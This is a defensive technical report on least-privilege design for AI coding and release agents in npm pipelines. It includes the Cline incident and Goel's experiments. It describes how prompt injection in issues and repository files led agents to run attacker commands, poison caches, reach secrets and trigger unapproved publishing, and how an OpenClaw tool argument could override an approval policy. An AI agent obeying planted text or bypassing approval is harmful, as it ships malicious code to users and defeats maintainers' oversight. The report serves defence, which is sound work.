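# Least-privilege permissions and release attestations for AI coding and release agents

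## What a software release involves and what AI agents do in it

A software release is the publication of a version of a program for other people to use. Most open-source code reaches its users in packages, which are bundles of files that developers install from a public service called a registry. JavaScript developers mostly use the registry npm, which GitHub owns, and Python developers use PyPI. A project's maintainers, the people with authority over its code, have long used scripts for parts of the release work, and they now use AI agents for parts of it too. An AI coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a code repository and runs commands in it. A release agent is an AI agent that prepares, starts or monitors the publication of a version. An agent's operator is the person who instructs it and is responsible for its work.

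If an AI agent makes a mistake during a release, or an attacker hijacks it, harmful code may reach everyone who installs the package. A project therefore has to decide which steps an agent may carry out alone. Most release steps predate AI agents.

### From a commit to a user's machine

To fix a bug in a small JavaScript package, a developer or a coding agent edits the files and records the edit as a commit, a snapshot of the repository with its own identifier. The author then opens a pull request, which asks the project to accept the commit and gives others a place to discuss it. A maintainer reads the changed lines and, if they look right, merges them into the main branch, from which the project makes its releases. Anyone can open a pull request on a public project, but merging requires write access, so review determines whether a stranger's code becomes part of the project.

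Automated jobs do most of what follows. The jobs that build, test and publish a version form the release pipeline, which many projects run in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. A workflow file defines the jobs. Building turns the source into the files that users will run. These files can look quite different from the code the reviewer read, because a build may compress the source or add code from other packages. Testing checks that the result still behaves as expected. Many projects build and test every pull request, then do both again for the release.

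That last run usually starts when someone attaches a version tag, a label such as v3.2.1, to a commit. By convention, a higher first number (a major version) means the change may break users' own code, a higher second number (minor) means new features, and a higher third number (patch) means only fixes. In the sample workflow in npm's documentation, the pipeline starts when a tag beginning with "v" arrives. It fetches the tagged commit, installs the packages the project depends on, builds, runs the tests and uploads the result with a single command. The sample also turns off caching, because a cache could carry files from an earlier job into the new version. No step after the tag involves a person, so in a project that copies the sample unchanged, permission to create a tag amounts to permission to publish.

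A release candidate consists of the exact commit that a project proposes to publish and the exact files that the pipeline builds from it. After the upload, a distribution tag determines which users receive the version by default. Users who request a package without naming a version get the one tagged "latest", and they get a "beta" version only if they ask for it. npm also offers staged publishing, which holds the upload in a queue so that nobody can install it until a maintainer releases it.

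### What one publish credential can do

A publish credential is any secret or short-lived token that a registry accepts as permission to publish. Its holder can skip most of the steps above. Someone with a stolen npm token can upload unreviewed, untested files from a laptop, and users will receive them under the package's usual name.

Those users then run the files. npm's reference for version 11 of its command-line tool lists scripts called preinstall, install and postinstall among the steps of an ordinary installation. The package's publisher writes these scripts and can put any code in them, which is why Deno's *Run npm lifecycle scripts*, a tutorial for a rival JavaScript tool, treats them as a familiar route of attack. A malicious script can compromise developers' own computers and the servers that build other projects, and both often hold further credentials. Many projects accept any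 newer minor or patch version of the packages they use, so a routine reinstallation can fetch a bad version that nobody chose, unless a lock file fixes the exact versions.

The exposure shrank somewhat in July 2026. GitHub announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) that version 12 of npm no longer runs dependencies' installation scripts unless the developer has allowed them. This removes the attacker's easiest opportunity to run harmful code, but it does not protect people on older versions, and developers will go on allowing scripts that packages need to work. An attacker can also put the harmful code in the package's ordinary code, which runs as soon as a program loads it.

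According to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), an attacker who found a leaked token of one common type could also take over the account, create new tokens and add another maintainer. These tokens skip two-factor authentication (2FA), in which a person gives a second proof of identity with a device or code. Since the end of July 2026, a person has had to pass 2FA to make such changes. The tokens can still publish directly, but GitHub expects to end that around January 2027. After that, they will be able to read private packages and stage a version for a person to approve. A project can already avoid storing a secret by using trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts a named workflow's signed identity instead. The workflow proves its identity with an OpenID Connect (OIDC) identity token, a short-lived signed statement that names the repository and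 the workflow.

### Least privilege when the program makes its own choices

The general answer to such risks is least privilege. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user of a system should work with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or an error. The rule also helps investigators, because if someone misuses a privilege, fewer programs could have been responsible and so fewer need checking. People who apply least privilege today usually add a time limit, so that each person, program or agent has only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it.

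Least privilege is fairly easy to apply to a conventional release script. The script does what its author wrote, so a careful reader can list every file it opens and every service it calls. An agent receives a goal and chooses its own actions, so no such list exists in advance. The operator has to guess which permissions the agent will need, and granting extra ones reduces interruptions.

One response is to have a second model decide when to interrupt the user. In October 2026 GitHub (2026) made "assisted permissions" generally available in its Copilot coding tools. When the agent wants to run a command, reach a file path or open a web address, a language model allows the request if it judges it clearly safe and otherwise leaves the decision to the user. This probably works better than asking a tired person to approve requests all day. But the model screens requests one at a time, and the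 agent still has the same access when the model makes a mistake.

An agent also reads text written by strangers, including bug reports, pull request descriptions, error logs and the documentation of other people's packages. An ordinary script that processed a bug report would simply store it, but a language model cannot reliably tell the information in such text from commands. Prompt injection is text planted in this material that makes an agent follow someone else's instructions. It opened the way to a rogue release of the coding tool Cline in 2026.

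*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) presents a threat model in which the agent is "benign but fallible". The attacker can only put text where the agent will read it, and cannot alter the agent's code or the machines it runs on. Goel describes an agent as A = (M, T, E, P): a model, its tools, the environment in which it runs and the privileges available to it. The danger arises when P exceeds the minimum for the task and the agent can use the excess through its tools. For instance, a coding agent may follow a command in a README file, the introductory document of a repository, and that command has access to any passwords in the environment. Release pipelines increase the danger because an agent confined to a sandbox, an isolated space with few permissions, may still be able to start a workflow that holds production credentials, which Goel calls privilege amplification.

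Goel also tested the idea on a small scale. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had five tools, including a command shell and a way to run a pipeline, and went through each of four scenarios ten times without defences.

| Scenario | Unsafe runs out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Used the shell although the task needed only reading and writing files | 4 |
| Followed instructions planted in repository files | 9 |
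| Reached secrets held in the environment | 10 |
| Ran a pipeline script that sent secrets out | 10 |

Simple defences, such as a fixed list of permitted tools and an environment cleared of secrets, substantially reduced these numbers. Goel designed the scenarios to bring out the failures, and OpenAI has since replaced the model, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a current agent would fail in real work. The pipeline result depends least on the model, because a script runs with the pipeline's access regardless of who started it or how good their judgement is.

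### What agents do in releases today

Agents already supply much of the code that enters this process. By September 2026 they were starting over 40% of pull requests on GitHub, up from 17% in March, according to company figures in Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores*. The figures don't show how many of those pull requests ended up in a published package.

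Agentic Workflows, GitHub's tool for running agents in its pipelines, turns a maintainer's plain-English description of a task into a GitHub Actions workflow that a coding agent carries out. It became generally available on October 28, 2026. According to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026), GitHub's documentation presents the tool as an addition to conventional build, test and release pipelines, not a replacement for them.

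GitHub's collection of example agents includes Changeset, which chooses the next version number for a release, writes the changelog (the list of changes that users read) and proposes both in a pull request. *Meet the Workflows* reports that maintainers merged 22 of its 28 proposals, or 78%. These figures come from one company's project, and the report does not explain why the other six were not merged. The project does show a workable division of labour, in which the agent does the tedious part and a person can still refuse the result.

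Changeset relies on what contributors write about their own changes. Under the instructions that GitHub (2026) revised in February, the agent reads a pull request's title and description, looks at the changed files, decides whether users need to hear about the change, and picks patch, minor or major. If the pull request is very large, over roughly 200 files, the agent uses only the commit messages, which the contributor wrote. A contributor who described a breaking change as a small fix might therefore get a patch number for it, and users install patches with the least thought. The maintainer who merges the pull request has the last chance to notice the error.

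Agentic Workflows applies least privilege by giving the agent read-only access and having separate jobs, each with its own narrow permissions, carry out the actions it proposes, such as opening a pull request (GitHub, *Safe Outputs*). GitHub (2026) also describes a sandbox, a firewall and a job that scans proposed changes for threats before they are applied. Projects can override these defaults, and the protections do not cover workflows that grant direct write permission or add custom jobs, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026).

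Some maintainers give AI a smaller role. Doubrovkine (2026) maintains a Ruby library for Slack, where a scheduled workflow regenerates code from Slack's published definitions and opens a pull request. The changelog entry used to contain only "Update API" and a date, with no description of the changes. GitHub's Copilot command-line tool now writes that description. A mistake in it could mislead a reviewer, but writing it does not in itself require permission to publish.

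### Provenance, attestation and approval

When an agent has helped prepare a release, a project may want evidence that the release is fit to publish. Three kinds of statement provide this evidence, and people easily confuse them.

Build provenance is a signed record of the repository, commit and workflow that a pipeline used to build a package. npm creates it automatically when a public project uses trusted publishing from GitHub Actions or GitLab to publish a public package. Provenance is good evidence of a package's origin but not of its quality. If a maintainer merges malicious code by mistake, the pipeline will still attach valid provenance to the package.

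In an operator attestation, a person records what is to be released, on what evidence, and with what exceptions. For example, the operator might approve releasing version 3.3.0 from a given commit, with all tests passing except one on Windows whose failure they have investigated and accept. The operator may be wrong, but the attestation is useful because a person has taken responsibility for specific claims that others can check. An agent may draft the wording, but the operator remains responsible for it.

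A release approval is a person's decision, given through a channel the agent cannot use, that specific files may go public. In npm's staged publishing, a pipeline can queue a version with its identity token, but npm rejects that token for the command that releases the version and requires a maintainer to sign in and pass 2FA. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same arrangement, which they called separation of privilege, because a lock with two keys held separately withstands any single accident, deception or breach of trust.

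The difference matters most when the statements disagree. Suppose an operator attests to one commit, and someone then moves the version tag to another before the pipeline starts. The provenance will correctly name the second commit, but the attestation will still describe the first. A maintainer who reads only the attestation will approve files that nobody has attested to. Comparing the commit identifiers in the two statements would reveal the mismatch.

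### An example project

This report illustrates the controls with an invented package, lantern-csv. The package is a JavaScript library on npm that reads tables of data, and its code is in a public GitHub repository. Three people maintain it. A coding agent fixes bugs and opens pull requests, and a release agent prepares versions and starts the pipeline. For each version, the operator is the maintainer who instructs the release agent.

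The project publishes 20 releases a month. Sixteen are betas under the "beta" tag, for users who have asked to try them, and four are stable versions under "latest", which everybody else receives. A bad beta would affect only a few volunteers, so the maintainers might reasonably want to let the release agent publish betas without asking. But an ordinary npm token that lets the agent publish a beta also lets it publish a version under "latest".

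## Finding every way an agent could publish

If the maintainers of lantern-csv took the npm token away from their release agent, the agent might still be able to publish. It may have permission to start a workflow that holds the token, change a script that such a workflow runs, or leave a file where the workflow will pick it up. No settings page lists these permissions together, because nobody granted them as publishing rights. The project's first task is to list them, and drawing a graph is a good way to do it.

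### Drawing the graph

The graph's nodes are identities (people, agents and the tokens they act under), files, caches, secrets, workflows and the registry. Four kinds of edge connect them. An identity or a workflow "can write" a file or a cache, "can read" a secret, and "can trigger" a workflow. A workflow "runs" its build scripts, the packages it installs, and any program it restores from a cache.

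To find out whether an agent can publish, begin a list with the agent as its only entry and add:

- every file or cache that something on the list can write;
- every secret that something on the list can read;
- every workflow that something on the list can trigger;
- every workflow that runs a file or cache on the list.

The search repeats until nothing new appears. If the list then includes a workflow that publishes, or a secret that the registry accepts, the agent has a way to publish to the registry.

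A coding agent that can change only the build script can still publish if the release workflow runs that script in a job that has the npm token. The agent never sees the token, but it can change the script to use it.

The method overstates some powers. An agent that can only start a release workflow can publish only what the project has already put on the branch, while an agent that can change what the workflow runs can publish anything. It helps to mark this difference on the drawing, along with the edges where a person has to act. Every useful coding agent has a path to the registry through its pull requests, and if a maintainer must merge them, that path is only as safe as the maintainer's review. Paths that require no human action deserve attention first.

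Prompt injection adds an edge from any text the agent reads to the agent. If an agent answers issues on a public repository, the list should begin with everyone with a GitHub account.

### Edges that come with the platform

Many edges exist because of GitHub's own rules, and a maintainer who reads only the project's files will miss them.

According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file names it, but any user with write access to a repository can read all the secrets configured in it. This is because someone who can write to the repository can usually write a workflow that names the secret. An agent that can push code can therefore read the npm token, unless the project keeps the token in an environment, a GitHub feature that can withhold secrets from a job until a reviewer approves. Organisations can also share one secret among several repositories,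 so an agent may be able to get the token through a repository unrelated to the package.

GitHub gives each workflow run a temporary token called GITHUB_TOKEN. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, most events caused with this token do not start further workflows. An agent that uses it to push a version tag will therefore not start the release, but it will if it pushes the tag with a personal access token, which acts on behalf of a user. The two full exceptions are workflow_dispatch, which starts a workflow on request, and repository_dispatch, which lets an outside program start one. RunsOn, a vendor of services for GitHub Actions, lists the required permissions as "actions: write" for workflow_dispatch and "contents: write" for repository_dispatch. A coding agent needs "contents: write" just to push a branch, so if repository_dispatch triggers a release workflow, every agent that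 can push a branch can also start a release.

Caches, which save time by keeping downloaded packages between runs, connect workflows that seem unrelated. GitHub's *Dependency caching* explains that runs share caches according to their branch or tag, regardless of workflow. Two workflows on the main branch therefore share a cache even if one answers bug reports and the other publishes the package. GitHub restores the contents unchanged and advises projects to treat them as untrusted input.

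Workflows also run other people's code through actions, which are ready-made steps that a workflow file refers to by name. If the file identifies an action by a version tag, whoever controls the action's repository can move the tag to different code. GitHub recommends using the full commit identifier instead, because one compromised action could access every secret in the repository.

### How a pipeline amplifies an agent's privileges

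The "can trigger" edges are the source of the privilege amplification that Goel described in May 2026. A workflow that a sandboxed agent starts often has production credentials, network access and permission to change live systems. Goel describes three ways an agent can use this access. It can read the workflow's logs, which may contain tokens. It can write a script and then trigger the workflow that runs it. It can also start several workflows in succession to get around an approval that would normally come before a deployment. In Goel's example, an agent processing a pull request obeys malicious comments in the code and triggers a production deployment that nobody approved.

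Goel ran each scenario in the experiment ten times without a defence and then ten more times with one, for 80 runs in all.

| Defence | Unsafe runs before | Unsafe runs after | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only the tools the task needs | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 36 seconds longer |
| Filter planted instructions out of files | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | about 54 minutes longer |
| Clear secrets from the environment | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 23 seconds longer |
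| Check pipeline scripts against a policy | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | about 3.5 minutes shorter |

Filtering did worst because, according to Goel, instructions hidden in material the agent needs for its task look much like legitimate content. The policy check saved time because the agent made fewer exploratory tool calls. Restricting the tools reduced the number of successful tasks from seven to six. One model and ten runs per cell are too few for a precise ranking, but the results fit the reasoning behind the graph. The defences that cut the agent off from a tool or secret worked every time, while the one that tried to filter what it read worked about half the time.

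### Cline, February 2026

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool, available as a code editor extension and as a command-line program on npm. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which an AI agent sorted and answered new GitHub issues. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan), describes a path he found from that agent to Cline's publish tokens. Cline confirmed the path in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026).

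| Step on the path | Permission that allowed it |
|---|---|
| A stranger's issue reaches the agent | A setting that let any GitHub user start the agent, with or without write access |
| The agent runs commands chosen by the stranger | A command shell among the agent's tools |
| The commands replace files in the cache | Write access to the main branch's cache, which GitHub then gave every workflow on that branch |
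| The nightly release workflow runs those files | A step in that workflow that restored packages from the cache |
| The attacker copies the publish tokens | Secrets that the nightly workflow needed in order to publish |
| The attacker publishes a version | Tokens that were valid for stable releases as well as nightly ones |

A cautious reviewer might well have approved the issue workflow. Its GitHub permissions only let it read the code and write on issues. The workflow could also access the cache, but nobody had to grant that access, and it appeared nowhere in the workflow file.

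The last step bypassed the maintainer's approval that Cline told Khan it required for production releases. The Visual Studio Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, the two registries for Cline's editor extension, tie a token to the publisher and not to a single extension, and on npm the nightly and stable versions shared one package. Anyone with the nightly tokens could therefore publish a stable version without approval.

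Khan reported the problem privately on January 1, 2026, tried three more times to reach Cline, and published the findings on February 9. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It replaced the tokens for the two extension registries correctly. On npm, according to Rizwan, staff deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They then checked a page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed none active because it did not list the exposed token.

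On February 10 an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline, and Khan told the company. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every previously issued token, but at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Cline released a corrected version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 and deprecated the bad one at 11:30. The exposure lasted about eight hours, as OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, also records.

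Incomplete revocation therefore let the attack happen after disclosure. Cline acknowledges that the token used on February 17 was the one it had failed to revoke eight days earlier. The token had probably leaked before Khan went public. Khan found that Cline's nightly workflows had failed in unusual ways between January 31 and February 3, with traces that pointed to a tampered cache. If Cline had acted promptly on the January 1 report, it would probably have prevented the theft.

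It is less certain that the thief got in through the AI agent. Khan reproduced the first step in a copy of the repository, where the agent followed the planted instructions every time. Khan considers the issue workflow the most obvious way in but does not claim to know that the attacker used it. Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done this way. The Hacker News reported that nobody had identified the attacker.

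Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, concluded from the registry's records that Cline had left a second opening by setting up trusted publishing without disabling publication by ordinary token. The rogue version lacked the provenance that Cline's legitimate releases carried, and the security company StepSecurity noticed within 14 minutes, but installs continued for hours. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, StepSecurity's report on the incident, put the number of downloads at about 4,000. That looks like ordinary traffic, since Plate gives the package's downloads as 418,545 over 30 days, or roughly 4,600 in eight hours. Some of the downloads will have come from automated systems rather than people.

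The harm was small. The attacker had added one script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Likhith considered this dangerous because OpenClaw has broad access to a computer and can run permanently in the background. Plate pointed out that the script neither installed nor started OpenClaw's background service, and thought the episode was closer to a prank. Plate's reading fits the evidence better. Still, an attacker could have used the same token to ship a script that stole passwords, and nothing in Cline's pipeline would have stopped it.

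### What has changed since

In June 2026 GitHub removed part of this path. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that a workflow can now read the shared cache but not write to it if an outsider can start the workflow and it runs in the context of the default branch. This restriction should apply to a workflow like Cline's, which started whenever anyone opened an issue.

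Workflows that start on a schedule, on a push or on a manual request can still write to the cache. This leaves a gap for agents in particular. If a project has its agent read new issues once a night instead of replying immediately, the trigger becomes trusted and the workflow can write to the cache, but the agent is still reading strangers' text.

In May 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, without needing an AI agent or a stored token. According to Rapid7, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. The attacker got in through a workflow that ran code from an outsider's pull request with the project's own privileges, then altered the cache, waited for the release workflow to restore it, and took the identity token for trusted publishing from that workflow's memory. GitHub (2026) has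 since changed its standard checkout step, which copies code into a workflow, to block common ways of running outsiders' code with a project's privileges. The inventory should therefore count permission to request an identity token as a publish credential wherever the registry trusts the workflow.

### The routes in lantern-csv

Suppose lantern-csv grew the way most small projects do. The release agent runs on a maintainer's laptop under the maintainer's user account, where an npm login is saved. It has a personal access token that can push code and start workflows. The coding agent runs in GitHub Actions every night on the main branch, reads new issues and proposes fixes. It also has a personal access token, which can change workflow files and merge into the main branch. The maintainers gave it this token because tests on pull requests opened with GITHUB_TOKEN don't run until someone approves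 them, and they were tired of doing that.

Pushing a version tag starts the stable release workflow, which publishes with a stored npm token. A separate beta workflow starts on request and takes a distribution tag as input. Releases and some tests run on an old server that a maintainer owns. A trial of trusted publishing last year left a connection on npm to a workflow the project has since deleted.

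| Route to the registry | Permission to remove | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The release agent uses the npm login on the laptop | Access to the maintainer's user account; give the agent its own | The agent can't deprecate a version or move a distribution tag |
| The release agent pushes a version tag | The right to create tags that begin with "v" | A maintainer pushes four tags a month |
| The release agent starts the beta workflow and enters "latest" | The free choice of tag; fix it as "beta" in the workflow | Stable versions can no longer go out through this workflow |
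| The coding agent edits a workflow to read the npm token | The right to change workflow files; move the token to an environment that needs a reviewer | Maintainers make pipeline fixes themselves and approve each job that uses the token |
| The coding agent changes the build script and merges the change | The right to merge or push to the main branch | Small fixes and dependency updates wait for a maintainer |
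| The coding agent alters the cache that a release restores | The release workflows' use of the cache | Releases take longer, because they download every package again |
| The coding agent's tests alter the server that later runs a release | The agent's use of that server | The project loses any test that needs its own hardware |
| The coding agent creates a workflow with the name in the old npm connection | The connection on npm | Nothing |

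Deleting the old connection has no downside and dropping the cache adds only a few minutes to each release, so a project can do both on the first day. Dropping the shared server then would also be reasonable. GitHub advises against using such machines for public repositories because untrusted code can leave lasting changes on them, whereas GitHub's own machines start clean for each job.

Removing the agent's right to merge creates the most work. If the coding agent produces 40 small fixes a month, someone now has to read all 40, because a maintainer who merges them unread is in effect letting the agent publish that way again. Requiring approval to use the token also adds work, because it applies to betas as well as stable versions, and 16 betas a month means 16 more interruptions. Some maintainers will want to leave the token without an approval step for the sake of betas until they have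 a credential that can publish only betas.

### Checking a route without publishing

A test is harmless if nothing bad happens when it succeeds. The tester should use the agent's own account and token, because testing from a maintainer's account shows only what maintainers can do. Tests that could start a release need a rehearsal repository, a private copy with the same workflows but no secrets, where the publishing command only prints a message. Branch and tag rules may not copy over with the files, so someone has to recreate them and check them against the originals.

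On the laptop, the command "npm whoami" prints the name of the logged-in user and changes nothing. It should fail under the agent's new account. It should also fail with a token that a maintainer has just revoked, which makes it a good test of revocation. Cline now requires staff to test the old credential itself or match its fingerprint, and no longer accepts a management page as proof of revocation.

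The tag rule and the beta workflow need to be tested in the rehearsal repository. The agent should try to push a tag such as v0.0.1, which GitHub should refuse, and then ask for a beta with the tag "latest", which the workflow should no longer accept. In the live repository, the agent can try to push a branch that adds a comment to a workflow file, and then try to push a spelling correction to the README straight to the main branch. GitHub should refuse both, but either change would be harmless if it got through.

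A test job in the rehearsal repository can show whether a job can reach the token without a reviewer. The test job references a dummy secret in a protected environment and prints only whether the secret is present. It should wait for approval.

The log of the last release shows whether it restored a cache. The log is better evidence than the workflow file because some set-up steps use caching even when the file has no obvious line enabling it. GitHub also publishes a query for CodeQL, its code-scanning tool, that checks workflow files for cache poisoning, and it advises against using caches in release workflows. The query focuses on workflows that run an outsider's code directly, so it may miss one in which a hijacked agent runs the commands.

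To test the shared server, one job can leave an empty file outside its working folder and a later job can look for it. If the later job finds the file, the machine keeps changes between jobs and an agent's tests could affect a release. The old npm connection can be checked on the package's settings page alone. npm allows up to ten trusted publisher connections for each package, and each should match a workflow the project still uses.

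### Repeating the check

Cline's release tokens became reachable when a commit to a different workflow, written to save maintainers time on bug reports, completed the path. Reviewing only the files that mention publishing would have missed it, so any workflow change is a reason to go through the graph again. For a project the size of lantern-csv, this might take a quarter of an hour. GitHub lets a project name code owners for the workflow folder, which makes a designated reviewer approve each change there, and that reviewer can update the route table at the same time. Since June 2026, according to GitHub, projects can also set a policy on who may trigger workflows and with which events. Such a policy would catch some new edges before a reviewer has to.

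Some changes never appear in a pull request. A maintainer may create a token, add a secret or connect a new trusted publisher through a settings page, and an agent may gain a tool when someone edits its configuration on a laptop. The platform also changes. Khan notes that in November 2025, a month before Cline introduced its agent, GitHub began discarding old cache entries much faster, which made the attack on Cline's cache considerably easier. A monthly check, in addition to the one after each workflow change, would catch most of these changes.

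## Limiting what a coding agent can read, run and change

After the routes to the registry are closed, lantern-csv's coding agent still reads strangers' issues every night and proposes fixes. An attacker who plants instructions in an issue can use any access the agent has for that job, so the maintainers have to decide the minimum access it needs.

### Instructions and enforced limits

The easiest way to limit a coding agent is to write the limit in its project instructions. Most coding agents read these from a file, such as AGENTS.md or, in Anthropic's Claude Code, CLAUDE.md, and will usually follow a line like "do not publish". But according to Anthropic, such instructions only influence what the model tries to do, while Claude Code, the program that carries out the model's commands, determines what is allowed. If the agent's machine holds no publish credential, the agent cannot publish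 even if it ignores the instruction.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) likewise count a check as enforcement only if something independent of the model can stop an action before it takes effect. A model's own compliance doesn't qualify because it is probabilistic, can't be verified against every hostile input, and leaves no record of a policy decision. The reviewers still see value in training models to respect instructions, because the independent check then has fewer bad requests to catch.

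In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) measured how well an instruction keeps agents from choosing over-privileged tools. They ran eight models through the 544 scenarios of ToolPrivBench, a benchmark introduced in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026). Each scenario offers six tools, any one of which can finish the task. To change an employee's manager, for example, the agent can use three ordinary personnel tools or three far more powerful ones, such as a tool that writes directly to the database. Each ordinary tool fails once with a temporary error and works on the second call, so an agent never needs a powerful one.

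The instruction was to use minimum permissions, avoid elevated tools unless absolutely required, and retry at the same level after a failure. It cut the share of scenarios in which the model used a powerful tool from 77.2% to 53.5% for Qwen3.5-397B and from 16.0% to 4.8% for GPT-5.2. The share rose from 62.9% to 67.3% for DeepSeek-v3.2, although that model tried more of the ordinary tools first. Newer models may follow the instruction better, but these models were not under attack, and an attacker's text would work against the instruction.

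There is less evidence about coding agents specifically. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four of them with a rules file and four boundaries, but fifteen runs per arm were too few to reach a conclusion on several of its hypotheses.

Some limits are stronger than an instruction but weaker than a hard block. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews risky actions before they run. If the user says "don't push", the classifier treats that as a reason to block a push. But according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, it rereads the conversation at each check, so the limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee. Deny rules apply in every mode, but they match the text of a command, and in an optional setting called Code Mode, Claude can run shell commands in forms the rules miss. A rule against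 "npm publish" is a useful guard against accidents, but withholding the publishing credential is stronger protection, because the registry then rejects the upload however the agent words the command.

### Tools, arguments, data and sub-agents

Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege at five levels: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the arguments it passes, the data that comes back, and the authority it hands to other agents.

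*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes how an agent can get more tools than its task requires. Its example is GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents find and call tools. An agent that connects with a classic personal access token carrying the "repo" scope gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarising one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools. The lantern-csv agent needs a few more, to edit files, run tests and propose a pull request. The command shell is difficult to limit because it can stand in for almost any tool the maintainers remove. Goel stopped an agent from misusing the shell by removing it, but an agent that has to run tests needs some way to run commands, and the sandbox has to contain them.

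An agent may also need a permission for only part of its task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes an agent that copies a timeout setting from one source file to another. It needs the second file only for the last step, but a fixed list of allowed files leaves that file open for the whole run. The paper's PORTICO program checks each of the agent's tool calls, granting access when the step begins and withdrawing it when the step ends. Ordinary projects rarely need this precision for source files, but they do for credentials, because an attacker could still use a token that the agent no longer needs.

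The arguments an agent can pass to a tool matter as much as which tools it can call. The lantern-csv beta workflow was dangerous because whoever started it could enter "latest" as the distribution tag. GitLab's *GHSA-cqwv-9qjx-vxw2* (2026), an advisory dated July 2, describes a similar flaw in OpenClaw, the agent that the attacker on Cline installed on users' machines. Operators can set the approval policy for OpenClaw's Skill Workshop feature to "pending" so that changes wait for a decision, but the agent could override that setting by including "apply: true" in its own tool call. The flaw affected all versions before 2026.5.6 and has a medium severity score of 5.3 out of 10. GitLab classifies it as reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision.

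OpenClaw correctly kept its approval rule outside the model, but the program let the model supply the value that turned the rule off. A maintainer can look for the same mistake by listing every argument an agent can fill in and seeing whether any of them skips a check. Such arguments typically have names like "force", "apply", "skip-tests" and "dry-run". The safe approach is to set their values in a workflow or settings file that the agent cannot edit.

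Data returned to the agent also needs limits, since test logs can contain tokens and configuration files can contain passwords. Clearing secrets from the environment eliminated that leak in Goel's tests. But two permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together, such as reading a private file and posting a public comment. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa address this with Meta's Agents Rule of Two, under which no session should combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. The lantern-csv agent reads strangers' issues and opens public pull requests, so it should not have access to anything secret. This restricts the project very little because its code is already public.

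A coding agent may start sub-agents, such as one to investigate an issue and another to write the fix. The investigator doesn't need to write files, but *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that a single policy for the whole task cannot give two agents different authority. In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier reviews a sub-agent's assignment, each of its actions and its final report. The sub-agent still works under the same block and allow rules as its parent, and Claude Code ignores any permission mode in the sub-agent's own definition. Maintainers who want an investigator with fewer permissions can run it as a separate job with a read-only token and pass its findings to the job that writes the fix. The findings may still carry an attacker's instructions, so the second job needs its own limits.

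### The sandbox and the repository token

A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files and network connections an agent can use, whatever command it runs. OpenAI's coding agent Codex starts in a sandbox by default, where it can edit files in its workspace but has no network access unless the user turns it on. With network access on, OpenAI can apply rules about destinations to scripts and any programs they start, so an agent cannot get around the rules by writing a test that makes the connection.

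A sandbox has no information about what the user wanted, however. Surapani and colleagues note that it can stop a command that deletes the whole disk but cannot determine whether a permitted file transfer serves the task. They find the same trade-off wherever a check is placed, with checks closer to the model having more context but less power to stop an action than those closer to the resource.

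Installing npm dependencies and publishing an npm package normally use the same registry address, so a list of permitted hosts that lets the agent install also lets it publish if it has a credential. The lantern-csv workflow can install the dependencies before the agent starts and then block the registry, but this prevents the agent from trying out a new dependency by itself.

It also matters whether a blocked command can run again outside the sandbox. Claude Code allows this by default, and a broad allow rule can approve the retry without a prompt. Its strict sandbox mode turns the retry off.

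The repository token determines what the agent can do on GitHub. Instead of using a personal token, lantern-csv can register a GitHub App, an identity that belongs to the project's automation rather than to a person. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa note that an app's tokens expire after one hour and can be restricted to named repositories and permissions. The coding agent needs permission to read issues and to write contents and pull requests in one repository, but not to change workflow files or settings. The maintainers handed over a personal token so that tests would start on a pull request, and an app's token can start them too.

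Permission to write contents is still broad. It covers repository_dispatch and, unless the repository's rules forbid them, pushes to the main branch and new tags. For an agent that reads strangers' text every night, the better design is that of GitHub Agentic Workflows, where the agent can only read and a separate job opens the pull request.

### Files that need a maintainer's review

Some files in a repository control programs that later run with more access than the agent has. A maintainer should review changes to these files, even when the agent may freely edit everything else.

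| Files | What a harmful change could do | Default protection in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow definitions in .github/workflows | Run new commands in a job that can publish | Neither Claude Code nor Codex |
| package.json and the lock file | Add an installation script or replace a dependency | Neither |
| Build and release scripts | Alter the published files or copy a token | Neither |
| .npmrc and the .husky folder | Point installations at another registry, or run code when a maintainer commits | Claude Code |
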